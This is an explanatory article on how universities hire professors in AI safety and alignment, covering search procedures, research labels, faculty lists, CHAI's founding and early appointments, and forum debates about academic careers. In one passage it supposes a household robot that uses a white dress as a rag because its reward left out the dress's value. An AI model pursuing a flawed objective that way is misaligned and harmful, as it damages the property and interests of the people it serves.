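# Faculty hiring for alignment and AI safety research

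## How professors are hired, and who counts as an AI safety professor

AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems, including catastrophic harm. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. A small number of professors now give one or the other as their field, but universities do not organise themselves around either. These professors work in computer science, statistics, engineering or philosophy, and colleagues from those disciplines chose them. A university that hires someone who works on alignment may think it is hiring a safety researcher, or it may think it is hiring a statistician or a roboticist, without the committee counting an interest in safety for or against the candidate. The hiring procedure affects this because it determines where in the process a label such as "AI safety" can appear and who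 reads it.

### A North American search, step by step

A tenure-track post leads, after a fixed number of years, to a review for tenure, a permanent appointment that the university can end only for narrow reasons. Under UC Santa Barbara's *Procedures for Recruitment of Senate Faculty and Other Permanent Academic Appointments* (2026), a department must have an allocated post and the provost's approval before it recruits anyone. Getting approval is one of the harder parts of hiring, according to Physics Today's *So you want to hire a professor*, an article about physics departments that puts a typical hire at well over a year and a half. Departments usually argue for a post by pointing to a gap in teaching or research, so the field can affect the decision before there are any candidates.

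The department then writes an advertisement, which may name the fields it wants (the advertised areas) or invite candidates from the whole discipline (an open search). University of Washington's *Policy guidelines for faculty searches* typically let the search committee write the description, provided it is consistent with the wording under which the university allocated the post. The guidelines list disagreement over a search's focus as a common reason that searches fail. Georgia Tech's *Guidance on the Search Process for Academic Faculty* (2024) suggests that departments consider naming no research area, which widens the pool and leaves them free to hire the best person. It also requires the offer to match the advertised position and tells committees to base their scoring sheet on the expectations in the advertisement. An open search therefore lets alignment researchers compete even if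 the department did not set out to hire one, but they lose the scoring advantage they would have if the advertisement named their field.

Candidates send a CV, a teaching statement and a research statement, which describes past work and future plans. Senior researchers, mostly from outside the hiring university, send confidential letters about them. In *Introduction* (2022), which opens a blog series on the 2021–22 job market, Elizabeth Bondi describes applying for 79 posts at 61 universities, doing 19 full interviews and reaching the offer stage at 15, an unusually good result. She wrote about 20 versions of her research statement, and working out how to pitch herself was one of the hardest parts. Her field was AI for social impact, in areas such as conservation and health. She finally emphasised uncertainty and human-agent collaboration, themes that computer scientists could recognise as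 part of their field even if they had no interest in conservation.

At Georgia Tech, at least two committee members read each application. The committee interviews a long list of perhaps five to fifteen people and invites two to five to campus. *Hidden Curriculum of Faculty Job Search*, a candidate's account of the 2023–24 cycle, says it helps enormously to have a "champion", a member of the department who knows the candidate's work and will speak for it. Official guidance doesn't mention this. A department where nobody works near alignment is unlikely to have a champion for alignment itself, but it may well have one for machine learning or computer security, so it makes sense for candidates to write their statement with that reader in mind.

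The campus visit takes a day or two and centres on the job talk, a research presentation to the department. One-to-one meetings with faculty and students fill the rest. *Hidden Curriculum of Faculty Job Search* advises framing the talk for people outside the field and warns that everyone a candidate meets, including students, writes a review. At UC Santa Barbara, the faculty then vote on the proposed candidate, and the department extends a "soft offer". At Georgia Tech, the head of the unit decides with the dean who gets the offer. The candidate then negotiates salary and start-up money, often around a second visit. According to Liu, who began looking at computer science postings in autumn 2022, applications usually run from October to January, video interviews from December to March, campus interviews from January to April, and offers from February to May.

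Most of the people who attend the job talk and vote on the candidate do research in other areas. A database researcher has to be able to see why the candidate belongs in the department, and relies largely on how the work is labeled to judge that.

In Britain, the usual entry post is a lectureship, which normally becomes permanent after probation, without an American-style tenure review. Titles now vary, and the University of Cambridge directory of AI researchers includes lecturers, assistant professors and principal investigators. A principal investigator may lead a group and hold grants, with or without a tenure-track post. Research institutes in Germany rely heavily on such researchers. A group leader there may run a laboratory and supervise doctoral students for years without holding a chair, and so would be missed by anyone counting only professors.

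### The labels

Six terms recur in advertisements, statements and grant calls.

| Term | Meaning | An example research question |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Research on preventing harm from AI systems, including large-scale and catastrophic harm | Which safeguards would stop a model from helping a novice to make a weapon? |
| Alignment | The part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend | How can people supervise a system whose work they are unable to check? |
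| Robustness | Research on keeping a model's behaviour reliable under unusual or deliberately hostile inputs | If a model refuses a dangerous request, does it still refuse when an attacker rewords it? |
| Interpretability | Research on explaining what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs | Do the internal states of a chess program correspond to concepts that human players use? |
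| Machine learning theory | Mathematical study of when and why learning algorithms work | How many examples does an algorithm need before its error on new data falls below a given bound? |
| Trustworthy AI | An umbrella term that usually covers robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and security | Can a diagnostic model be accurate for every group of patients without leaking their records? |

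The terms overlap a lot. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, treats interpretability and robustness as approaches to safety in its guide *AI safety technical research*, and notes that a lot of relevant academic work isn't labeled as safety research. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) draws the field's tools from four communities: machine learning theory, human-AI interaction, the training of large general-purpose models, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification. People in all four communities had their own jobs and journals long before anyone advertised jobs in AI safety.

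"Trustworthy AI" is the loosest of the six terms. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* groups it with governance and policy and uses it to mean fairness, accountability and transparency. Alignment comes under a separate heading, on the safety of large models. By contrast, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences uses the term in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* to request work on forecasting misalignment in the most advanced systems and overseeing systems with superhuman capabilities. A department that advertises a position in trustworthy AI could mean either, or may not have decided which.

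### Four places for a label

A research label can appear in the job advertisement, the candidate's statement, the appointment (title and department), and the name of the research group. Different people choose the label in each place, for different readers. The department writes the advertisement before it knows who will apply, and under rules like Washington's it has to keep to what the university approved. The candidate writes the statement for the committee. The university sets the title. The professor names the group, usually after arriving, and mostly for students and funders.

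Lena Ortiz is an invented candidate whose doctoral work tests whether a language model's internal activity can reveal that an answer is false when the answer itself looks correct. A department of statistics and data science advertises for an assistant professor in trustworthy AI. Ortiz applies with a statement that presents her as an interpretability researcher and mentions alignment once, under future plans. She is hired as Assistant Professor of Statistics and Data Science. Eight months later she puts up a website for the Ortiz Alignment Lab to attract doctoral applicants who care about alignment.

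Someone counting job advertisements will record Ortiz as a hire in trustworthy AI, someone counting by department will record a statistician, and someone searching the web for alignment labs will record an alignment professor. Each description is accurate. Before the alignment lab existed, the provost approved a hire in trustworthy AI, and Ortiz's colleagues voted for a good interpretability researcher, perhaps without having any opinion on alignment.

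Some of the four labels are also easier to find later than others. Titles and group names stay on public pages, while advertisements tend to disappear once the post is filled. Outsiders are least likely to see research statements, in which candidates explain themselves to the people who vote, because these are private unless the candidate posts them, as Bondi did. Group names are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are the weakest evidence of what a department wanted.

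Existing groups vary in the same way. 80,000 Hours lists eight academic groups in AI safety and describes the list as very incomplete. Five have "alignment" or "safety" in their names, including the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT and the Krueger AI Safety Lab at Cambridge. 80,000 Hours identifies a sixth, Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley, only by his name and his department, statistics.

### Three lists and their counts

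Estimates of the field's size have always been rough. 80,000 Hours estimated that around 300 people in companies, non-profits and universities were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022, with a 90% range of 76 to 536. There is no census of professors in the field, only lists that different organisations keep for different purposes.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI and funds research on them, publishes a list called the *AI Existential Safety Community* that professors apply to join. The list had 34 faculty members in April 2024 and 63 on 13 September 2026. All 34 are still listed, so the other 29 joined between those dates. Some of them were already established academics, including Elad Hazan of Princeton and Philip Torr of Oxford, both full professors, so growth in membership is weak evidence of growth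 in hiring.

This list is valuable as evidence because its members applied to join. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute AI existential ...*, the earlier lists were hard-to-find spreadsheets of names, which left it unclear whether the academics on them wanted to be known for safety. Members of the Future of Life Institute's community have said publicly that they do. They also had an incentive to say so, since the institute offers them travel money and a route to funding for their students and postdocs. A professor who does the same research but doesn't need the money, or dislikes the institute's politics, can choose not to apply.

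Even within this list, the total depends on who counts as a professor. Of the 63 people listed, 54 have the plain title of assistant, associate or full professor, and 28 of those are assistant professors. The other nine are three research professors, three people listed without a title, a visiting professor of law, a lecturer at an observatory, and Vincent Fortuin, who leads a research group at Helmholtz AI and TU Munich.

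Another list, kept by 80,000 Hours, is for students looking for a PhD supervisor. *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* had 58 names on 17 November 2025. The table has a feedback link but no form for joining, and it groups people by the safety problem their work might contribute to. Eleven are under interpretability, including David Bau of Northeastern and Ellie Pavlick of Brown. Dan Klein of Berkeley is under truthful AI, and Greg Durrett, listed at the University of Texas at Austin, is under human feedback. Both are researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. One person on the list, Peter Clark, works at the Allen Institute of AI, which is not a university. A person can be listed without ever having called their own work safety. That suits a student who wants good supervision on a relevant topic, but it makes the list poor evidence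 of how anyone was hired.

Only 19 of the 102 people on the two lists appear on both, so a rule that required both would include fewer than one in five.

A third criterion is affiliation with a centre such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety. A 2026 copy of its *Our People* page lists three faculty directors and 19 affiliated faculty. Seven of the 22 have their main appointment in computer science and five in aeronautics and astronautics. Others come from management science, medicine, psychiatry and social ethics, and two are emeritus professors. The centre also takes a broad view of safety, counting formal methods, control under uncertainty, transparency, governance and human-AI interaction among its research areas.

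The gap between Stanford's total and the others comes partly from different definitions of AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* defines AI existential safety research as work on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, or technical work that could help make that risk extremely low. Keeping autonomous vehicles from colliding qualifies only if it is part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. Mykel Kochenderfer, one of the Stanford centre's directors, leads a team that works on air traffic control, unmanned aircraft and autonomous vehicles, according to Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety*. He is a central figure in AI safety by the centre's standard, but those projects would meet the institute's definition only if they were shown to be part of such a plan.

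Which Stanford professors count as AI safety professors depends on the criterion. The institute's list has one, Clark Barrett. The 80,000 Hours list has three, Surya Ganguli, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Chelsea Finn. The centre's page has 22, including Barrett but none of those three. Together the three sources name 25 people, and only Barrett appears in more than one. Academic titles wouldn't settle the question either, because none on the centre's page or the institute's list of 63 contains the word "safety" or "alignment".

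## Established professors and their students, 2015 to 2021

The first professors in the United States to become known for AI safety already had tenure in other subjects when they took it up. AI safety had almost no academic base of its own. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) centers its history of the 2000s on two people who worked outside computer science departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded a non-profit in 2000, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Most research before 2014 was theoretical. Then Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and fast progress in neural networks attracted researchers and money. A department hiring in AI safety then would have found few people with a doctorate in it and few senior academics who could assess them in an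 external letter.

### Two professors change subject

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spent the first half of his career on mainstream AI. He and Peter Norvig wrote a textbook that 1,547 colleges and universities use, according to TIME. Around 2013 he became preoccupied with what would happen if the field succeeded. *AI and Uncertainty* recounts that part of his answer came to him on the Paris Metro in the winter of 2014, during a sabbatical. He thought designers should build machines that work with people to realise complicated, changing goals, rather than give a machine an objective and step back.

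Max Tegmark was a cosmologist when the University of Pennsylvania gave him tenure in 2003, and he moved to MIT the next year, according to MIT's *Max Tegmark*. Wiblin and Harris (2022), in *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*, date his research group's move to machine learning to about 2016, after 25 years of work on cosmology. Tegmark told them that he used to complain that people didn't take AI safety seriously, but on 1 January 2015 he promised his wife to stop complaining about anything he wasn't trying to fix. He credits that promise with the creation of the Future of Life Institute and its first conference in Puerto Rico. His dates don't quite fit, since Wiblin and Harris also date the institute's founding to 2014.

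MIT still introduces Tegmark's research as precision cosmology, and describes his current main focus as "the physics of intelligence". On his Future of Life Institute page, he says he aims to replace black-box neural networks with intelligible systems that people could prove to be beneficial. In one project, his group tested whether a program could recover 100 physics equations from data generated with them. Using historical data on the planets, their code found in an hour that orbits are ellipses, which had taken Johannes Kepler four years. This work can be read as physics, interpretability or safety research, depending on the reader's field.

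Neither Russell nor Tegmark credits tenure for his change of subject in these accounts, but it is easy to see how it helped. An assistant professor who changes field a few years before review has to build a new reputation quickly, and the university has to find outside experts in the new field to assess it. Tenured professors can publish little for a while, or publish work that colleagues find odd, without risking their jobs. They can also offer the new subject to doctoral students, who still graduate with an ordinary degree in computer science or physics.

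Tenure didn't come with money for a new centre, however. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic risks, understood that Russell wouldn't announce one without substantial new funding.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) opened at Berkeley in August 2016 under Russell's leadership. Open Philanthropy funded the launch with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, according to CHAI's notice of 29 August, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016).

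Seven other professors joined Russell at the start: Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths from Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern from Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja from Michigan. All seven already held faculty posts, so the centre could open without hiring a professor. In *Teaching human values to artificial intelligences*, Steele (2016) introduces Selman and Halpern as Cornell's experts in AI joining an effort to make machine decisions compatible with human values. Both kept their titles as professors of computer science.

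Dragan was the only assistant professor in the group. An untenured researcher could therefore take part, although Dragan's work also fit within the established field of robotics. Sklar's *Anca Dragan* describes it as turning complicated human behaviour into simple mathematical models that robots can use, for instance to help self-driving cars anticipate human drivers. A tenure committee could assess that work without a view on whether advanced AI threatened humanity.

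The launch grant averaged about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that with full funding the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year, and later about $7 million a year. He had roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust spread over ten years, but most of this money was already committed or soon would be. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for perhaps $7 million to $10 million. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, and knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial support soon.

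Open Philanthropy backed an academic centre because it expected the centre to help researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps move their careers into it. It also hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would secure a place for the subject within machine learning and AI. It gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

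Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* records a further $250,000 in January 2019 for a non-profit to hire engineers to work with the centre. In November 2019, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, the centre received $200,000 for research by graduate students and postdocs. In January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, Open Philanthropy renewed its main grant to expand research and student training. The renewal is listed at $11,955,246 over five years, though Open Philanthropy updated the amount in 2024. None of these grants lists a new professorship among its purposes, but they supported students and researchers who might later compete for one.

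### A problem that roboticists already had

Much of the centre's early alignment work concerned how a machine can learn what a person wants by watching what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that gets the highest total score over time. The method fails when the score leaves something out. At the launch, Russell gave the example of a household robot that is told to clean the bath and uses a white dress as a rag, because nobody told it that the clean dress was worth more than the clean bath.

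Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and estimates the reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for this in 2000, long before the centre existed.

A common version assumes that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals, but make mistakes. Let θ stand for one possible set of goals, and let Q(s, a; θ) be the long-run value, to someone with those goals, of taking action a in situation s. The probability that the person takes action a is then

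P(a | s, θ) = exp(βQ(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′; θ)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′, and a higher β means that the person chooses the best action more reliably. After seeing an action, the machine updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule: P(θ | s, a) is proportional to P(a | s, θ) × P(θ).

Suppose a self-driving car needs to merge, and its model treats the driver beside it as equally likely to be patient or in a hurry. A patient driver slows down to leave a gap 80% of the time, and a hurried one 20% of the time. If the driver slows down, the probability that the driver is patient rises from 50% to 80%. If the driver slows down again at the next merge, that probability rises to about 94%, assuming the two choices are independent given the driver's type. The car can then merge with more confidence. A household assistant could use the same calculation to estimate what its owner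 wants.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also known as an assistance game, adds a second player. The person and the machine share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine can't do well by guessing at a goal and pursuing it regardless, so it has a reason to watch, ask questions and sometimes defer. Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked on these games as a doctoral student. Filan (2021) interviewed him about them just before he started at MIT and asked, among other things, when an AI system should defer to people and whether it should have goals of its own.

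Researchers in human-robot interaction needed much of the same mathematics for more immediate reasons. Dorsa Sadigh, by then at Stanford, gave a talk at the University of Maryland on learning people's preferences by asking them to compare options, and on algorithms for robots that influence human behaviour. AI companies later used human comparisons to train chatbots.

Robotics and alignment research make different demands on the method. A car at a junction needs a good enough estimate of a fairly narrow goal. CHAI's proposed research topics included how to learn values from text and video, and how to account for people's inconsistency and limited ability to think things through. Alignment researchers also want the method to keep working when the machine is much more capable than the person. A roboticist on a search committee could value a candidate's contribution to the shared problem while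 ignoring that last aim or thinking it far-fetched.

### Stanford, Princeton and MIT

Dorsa Sadigh completed her doctorate at Berkeley in 2017 and was an assistant professor of computer science and electrical engineering at Stanford that year. Stanford's 2017 profile, *Dorsa Sadigh*, which is not a hiring announcement, lists her research area as the intersection of control theory, formal methods and human-robot interaction. In her dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh used the same vocabulary and sought provable guarantees about the performance of systems that work around people, such as semi-autonomous cars and medical robots.

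"Safe" was an ordinary word in control engineering, where a typical safety result is a proof that a vehicle will not crash. Sadigh's dissertation, like Kochenderfer's work on air traffic control, counts as AI safety research under a broad definition, but not necessarily under the Future of Life Institute's.

Sadigh's doctoral training was also only partly tied to CHAI. CHAI's *People* lists her among its alumni, but she began her doctorate in 2012, four years before the centre opened, and her advisers, Sanjit Seshia and Shankar Sastry, weren't among its founding professors. She started working with Dragan near the end of her doctorate, according to Stanford Engineering's *Dorsa Sadigh*.

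Jaime Fernández Fisac joined Princeton's electrical engineering department in August 2020. Princeton University's *Board approves 4 Computer Science faculty appointments* (2020), which also announces his associated position in computer science, describes him as a specialist in "robotics, control and artificial intelligence". He too had started at Berkeley before the centre existed, arriving in 2013. His doctoral research concentrated on collision avoidance and multi-agent systems, according to CHAI's *Jaime Fernandez Fisac*. He also worked on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with Dragan, Griffiths, Hadfield-Menell and another student, Vael Gates, which gave him direct experience of the centre's core alignment problem. Princeton's announcement doesn't mention this work, but it gives each new professor's field in only a few words.

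Fisac worked on autonomous vehicle safety at Waymo between Berkeley and Princeton, where he directs the Safe Robotics Laboratory, according to Princeton CITP's *Jaime Fernández Fisac*. His research areas have since widened, and he now lists "Human–AI safety", which includes preventing harm in dialogue and generated content, alongside robot learning and interaction.

Hadfield-Menell joined MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science in July 2021. In *School of Engineering welcomes new faculty*, MIT wrote that his research "focuses on the value alignment problem in artificial intelligence" and that he was also interested in connecting AI theory with practical robotics and in planning a robot's tasks and movements together. None of the other 14 new professors in the announcement has alignment listed as a research area. MIT's computing college instead used "human-compatible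 artificial intelligence", the term in the name of Russell's centre.

His dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an incomplete or incorrect incentive creates a conflict between a system and the people it acts for. The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics, where a principal hires an agent whose interests may differ from the principal's. His advisers were Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, all from CHAI. Of the three roboticists, he is the clearest example of someone the centre trained in alignment who then became a professor.

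### Two statisticians

Jacob Steinhardt joined Berkeley's statistics department in 2019, and Victor Veitch joined the University of Chicago's in 2020. The evidence of what their departments wanted is weaker than for Fisac or Hadfield-Menell, because it comes from which departments hired them and their published research, not from an announcement that names an area. Still, it explains why a statistics department might have wanted them.

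Steinhardt's doctoral work at Stanford was on robust learning. In statistics, a robust method gives a reasonable answer even if some of the data are wrong. If a list of 100 people's heights has one wrong entry of a million metres, the average is useless, but the median barely changes. The problem gets harder when each data point has thousands of measurements, because small errors in each one can add up to a large error overall. It also becomes a security problem if an attacker chooses which data to corrupt, for example by planting misleading examples in a model's training data.

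Steinhardt had publicly connected this kind of work to AI safety well before Berkeley hired him. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with researchers at Google, OpenAI and Berkeley. The paper presented safety as a set of machine learning problems. One was how a system should behave in conditions unlike its training data, a question a statistician could recognise without starting from the risk of human extinction.

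Veitch came to Chicago with a background in causal inference, which uses data to estimate what would happen if something changed. A classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, because most photographs of cows in its training data show fields, and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Researchers can use causal methods to test whether the prediction would change if only the background changed. This matters for AI safety because a system can appear to have learned the intended goal while relying on something that merely accompanied it in training. Causal inference was mainstream in statistics long before this application, so the connection alone is little evidence of why Chicago hired Veitch.

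### Did they hide their interest in safety?

These early safety researchers may have kept quiet about safety and been hired as roboticists or statisticians, or departments may have hired them because they were strong in those fields. Their public work before they were hired gives some idea of which is more likely.

Hadfield-Menell worked openly on alignment. He and Hadfield published *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* in 2018, three years before he started at MIT. Steinhardt co-authored one of the best-known papers in AI safety three years before he joined Berkeley. Anyone who looked at their publication lists would have seen these papers, though a busy colleague from another area may not have looked.

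There is little sign that Sadigh had a separate safety agenda to hide, so her case doesn't fit the hiding story either. A widely cited 2016 paper, described in Innovators Under 35's *Dorsa Sadigh*, studied how people drive around autonomous cars. Participants drove in a video-game-like simulation with several autonomous cars that followed preplanned routes, and the researchers used the participants' behaviour to study how human-driven and computer-driven cars interact. She later won early-career awards from the US Navy, the Air Force and the IEEE's robotics society, among others listed in IEEE Control Systems Society's *Dorsa Sadigh*. She won those awards after Stanford hired her, so they can't explain its decision, but they suggest that her standing in robotics didn't depend on interest from the AI safety community.

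Fisac's case is more ambiguous. He had worked on alignment as a student, Princeton introduced him as a roboticist, and he later added work on conversational AI. He may have waited until he had a job to pursue his real interest, or he may have been a roboticist who noticed that large numbers of people had started talking to chatbots. His work on collisions and on Waymo's vehicles was a substantial career in itself, and it would be odd to treat it as cover for another interest.

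On this evidence, ordinary academic strength explains the five appointments better than concealment does. The labels probably still helped persuade colleagues from other areas. Even Hadfield-Menell, whom MIT introduced with the word "alignment", had published at the main conference on human-robot interaction. A roboticist in the department could have supported him for that work, while an AI theorist might have been more interested in alignment. Only the confidential hiring file would show how much either counted. Announcements come after the vote, and may reflect how a new professor wanted to be introduced as much as why the department made the offer.

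The successful cases also leave out everyone who applied and failed. If several candidates presented their work mainly as alignment research in 2018 and received no interviews, that would be evidence that the label was a handicap, but they wouldn't appear on any university's list of new faculty. Former students who left academia or never applied are missing too. Among CHAI's doctoral alumni, Michael Dennis went to Google DeepMind, while Smitha Milli and Thomas Krendl Gilbert took postdoctoral posts at Cornell Tech. Their job titles don't show whether any of them applied for a professorship or, if so, how they described their work.

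## The argument over academic careers since 2021, and what publication counts show

After a few alignment researchers became professors, younger ones began to argue about whether to follow them. They argued mostly in public, on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people worried about AI risk post essays and criticise each other's. The posts are first-person opinion, often from people deciding on their own careers. But several of the writers made forecasts, and there is now enough publication data to check parts of them.

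### David Krueger's choice

David Krueger started as an assistant professor at Cambridge in 2021. *David Krueger*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives his subject as machine learning and the focus of his work as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. On the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* page, he wrote that the primary goal of his work was to increase AI existential safety. He was already at Cambridge by then, so this is evidence of what he meant to do in the job, but not of what he told the hiring committee.

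Soon after getting the post, Krueger explained his decision in *AI x-risk reduction* (2021), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. His main reason was that professors train people. He guessed that an academic could produce about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry, and that the gap would compound. If all ten became professors and did equally well, they would train another 100 in the following five years, while the three in industry would train nine. Reaching 100 requires all ten to find jobs in which they can train others, and Krueger didn't estimate how many would.

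He also thought a professor made a better advocate. He believed a tenure-track post at a top-20 university carried more status than a research job at a company, and that many academics saw employees of big technology companies as sell-outs. Companies also rarely tolerated outspoken advocacy, especially for rules that would threaten their business, and he thought radical changes in governance were probably necessary. Some of his reasons were personal. He didn't like coding much, had far more ideas than he could pursue alone, and disliked the idea of having a boss. He was willing to move anywhere in the world, but would have reconsidered academia if he couldn't get into a top-100 university.

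One commenter expected the field to grow mainly because good research opens up problems for other people, and said that doctoral students can get ordinary mentoring from any PhD programme. Another said that a tenure-track job at a top-20 university is much harder to get than a research job at a company. Someone replied that candidates who fail can still go to a company, having lost perhaps two years to a postdoc. A commenter who worked on language said that a safety-minded professor's own research might achieve little if nearly all the important work in that area needed large models and came from industry. The professor would then contribute only by training graduates who left for companies. Krueger suggested partnerships with industry, government money and experiments on small problems.

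### His update a year later

By September 2022 Krueger had discussed academic careers with many people entering the field. Those who preferred industry gave him three main reasons: advanced AI might arrive before an academic career paid off, companies had the largest models, and universities rewarded work that mattered less for existential safety. He thought each reason was valid but not decisive.

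On timing, he answered that academia was still the best place to train people quickly and give them credentials, which was probably worth more than direct research even if advanced AI came fairly soon. If it came very soon, disaster might be unavoidable, so he thought people should put more weight on slower scenarios, where their efforts could still make a difference. A commenter thought the same reasoning favored putting more weight on faster scenarios. If the field kept growing, 20 years of preparation might produce almost 1,000 times as much work as five, so each researcher would matter far more in the shorter scenario. Allowing for the chance that short scenarios are also harder, the commenter put the penalty for delay at about a factor of ten per decade. Another commenter guessed a factor of three to five.

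By those guesses, Krueger's ten researchers would be worth less if they finished training in five years than if they could start today. At a factor of ten per decade, the delay divides the value of their work by about 3.2 (the square root of ten), so the ten are worth about as much as three who could start today. At a factor of three per decade, they are worth nearly six. Krueger's argument therefore holds even with a fairly steep discount, provided that a professor really does produce ten researchers.

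Access to large models was a harder problem for Krueger. He expected academics to use open-source models or to get access from companies such as Anthropic, which seemed keen to collaborate, although he hadn't yet proposed anything concrete to them. He also suspected that large models were clunky to use even inside a company, and that junior staff there spent their time on big projects chosen by management. A commenter answering for DeepMind called both suspicions mostly false, but agreed that retraining a model was expensive and that projects were larger than in academia. Krueger admitted that he had done less work with large models than he wanted. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, university labs easily had the means to train a language model less than a decade ago, when a researcher could do it on a handful of processors.

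He conceded most on incentives, writing that they were real and that someone who wanted a faculty job might have to follow them to some extent. But top conferences were publishing more work on safety, and he thought researchers could bring even unfashionable ideas into academia if they treated them with enough technical rigour. Rigour would let the wider machine learning community use the work and help safety researchers tell whether they were making progress. A doctoral student with the right adviser could have almost total freedom of topic, and grants tended to give freedom too. He added that incentives elsewhere were hardly better, since companies are under pressure to build things whether or not they should, and online forums have no settled standards for judging research. In March 2023 Krueger returned to the theme in a short post, "Publish or Perish", urging people to make their work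 legible to existing academic communities.

Some commenters agreed that researchers too often assume they "cannot publish" on a topic when they need to explain it better. One of them still thought computer science was too dismissive of speculative work and favoured new algorithms too much over careful studies of how existing systems fail. Another pointed out that the downside of rigour is hard to see, because nobody can point to the discoveries a field missed by neglecting speculation.

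Krueger's forecast came out of this discussion. He thought there was a good chance that within about five years safety would be mainstream enough to be a good career move for an academic. That period ends around September 2027, about a year from now.

He was enjoying the job tremendously and had enough funding. His main complaint was that Cambridge wouldn't normally let him supervise more than eight doctoral students at once. Under that limit, he could train ten new researchers in five years, but not many more. He had also noticed that Cambridge allowed people without tenure-track posts to be principal investigators, with no teaching duties and perhaps less administration, but somewhat less prestige and security.

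### Where Krueger is now

Krueger has since left Cambridge, and he no longer expects technical research to be enough. Krueger spent six months helping to set up the British government's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* (2026). He told Mattila that he quit partly because he couldn't keep up his public outreach there, and partly because the institute's technical research and safety testing didn't seem adequate to the risk.

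David Krueger is now an assistant professor in "Robust, Reasoning and Responsible AI" at the Université de Montréal, according to *David Scott Krueger*, published by Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In 2025, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*, he received a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, which gives professors stable research funding. Mila's award notice, *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair*, describes his research as addressing AI alignment, safety and ethics. His stated aim has barely changed since he was at Cambridge, but neither of his faculty titles contains "safety" or "alignment".

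He also founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns to stop the race to develop superintelligent AI. On its fundraising page, Evitable calls him an "AI professor" and lists his credentials among the things that set it apart from similar groups. He had this use of a professorship in mind in 2021 when he argued that academics made better advocates. His other main argument, about training more researchers, looks weaker given his current views. Evitable writes in its appeal for funds that most current safety research is unlikely to be sufficient if alignment is hard. If so, there is less to gain from training ten more people to do it.

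### Rich universities with weak computer science departments

Stephen Casper, who received a faculty appointment in 2026, was a graduate student at MIT when he wrote a 2022 post about where to apply. He agreed that professors could do a lot of good through teaching, supervision and advocacy, and wished there were dozens more like Russell, Tegmark and Krueger. He thought extremely accomplished candidates should aim for MIT, Berkeley or Stanford. Others might do well at a wealthy university with strong students and mathematics but a disappointing computer science department, especially if the university was willing to spend money to improve it. A new professor could join during a wave of hiring and become influential as the department grew.

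To find such places, Casper used one website's lists of the world's top 60 universities overall, in computer science and in mathematics. He plotted each university's computer science rank against its overall and mathematics ranks, and looked for those that did much worse in computer science. He entered every rank below 60 as 61, so his plots don't distinguish 61st place from 200th. He warned that rankings aren't great in general, and that these didn't distinguish the kinds of computer science that matter for safety. Commenters disagreed about which ranking to use instead. A ranking based on publication counts put San Diego and Michigan above both Stanford and Berkeley, which one commenter thought was plainly wrong.

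Others doubted that many people would ever have the choice. One argued that the average computer science PhD from Berkeley or MIT probably couldn't become a professor even at a top-25 department. This commenter's cohort at Berkeley had about 100 computer science students, perhaps half of whom would want to be professors if they thought they could. *Computer Science Open Data* reports about 250 new computer science professors a year across 102 universities, or two or three per university in all areas combined. Half of that Berkeley cohort would be enough to fill about a fifth of those posts.

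The other difficulty was recruiting doctoral students. Professors depend on them to get research done, and strong applicants mostly want to go to strong departments. Casper thought the AI safety community might send good applicants to a professor whom other students would overlook. Another commenter gave some second-hand support for this, having heard that most of Krueger's lab had gone to Cambridge specifically to work with him. If so, a safety professor may need a famous department less than other professors do, at least for recruiting students.

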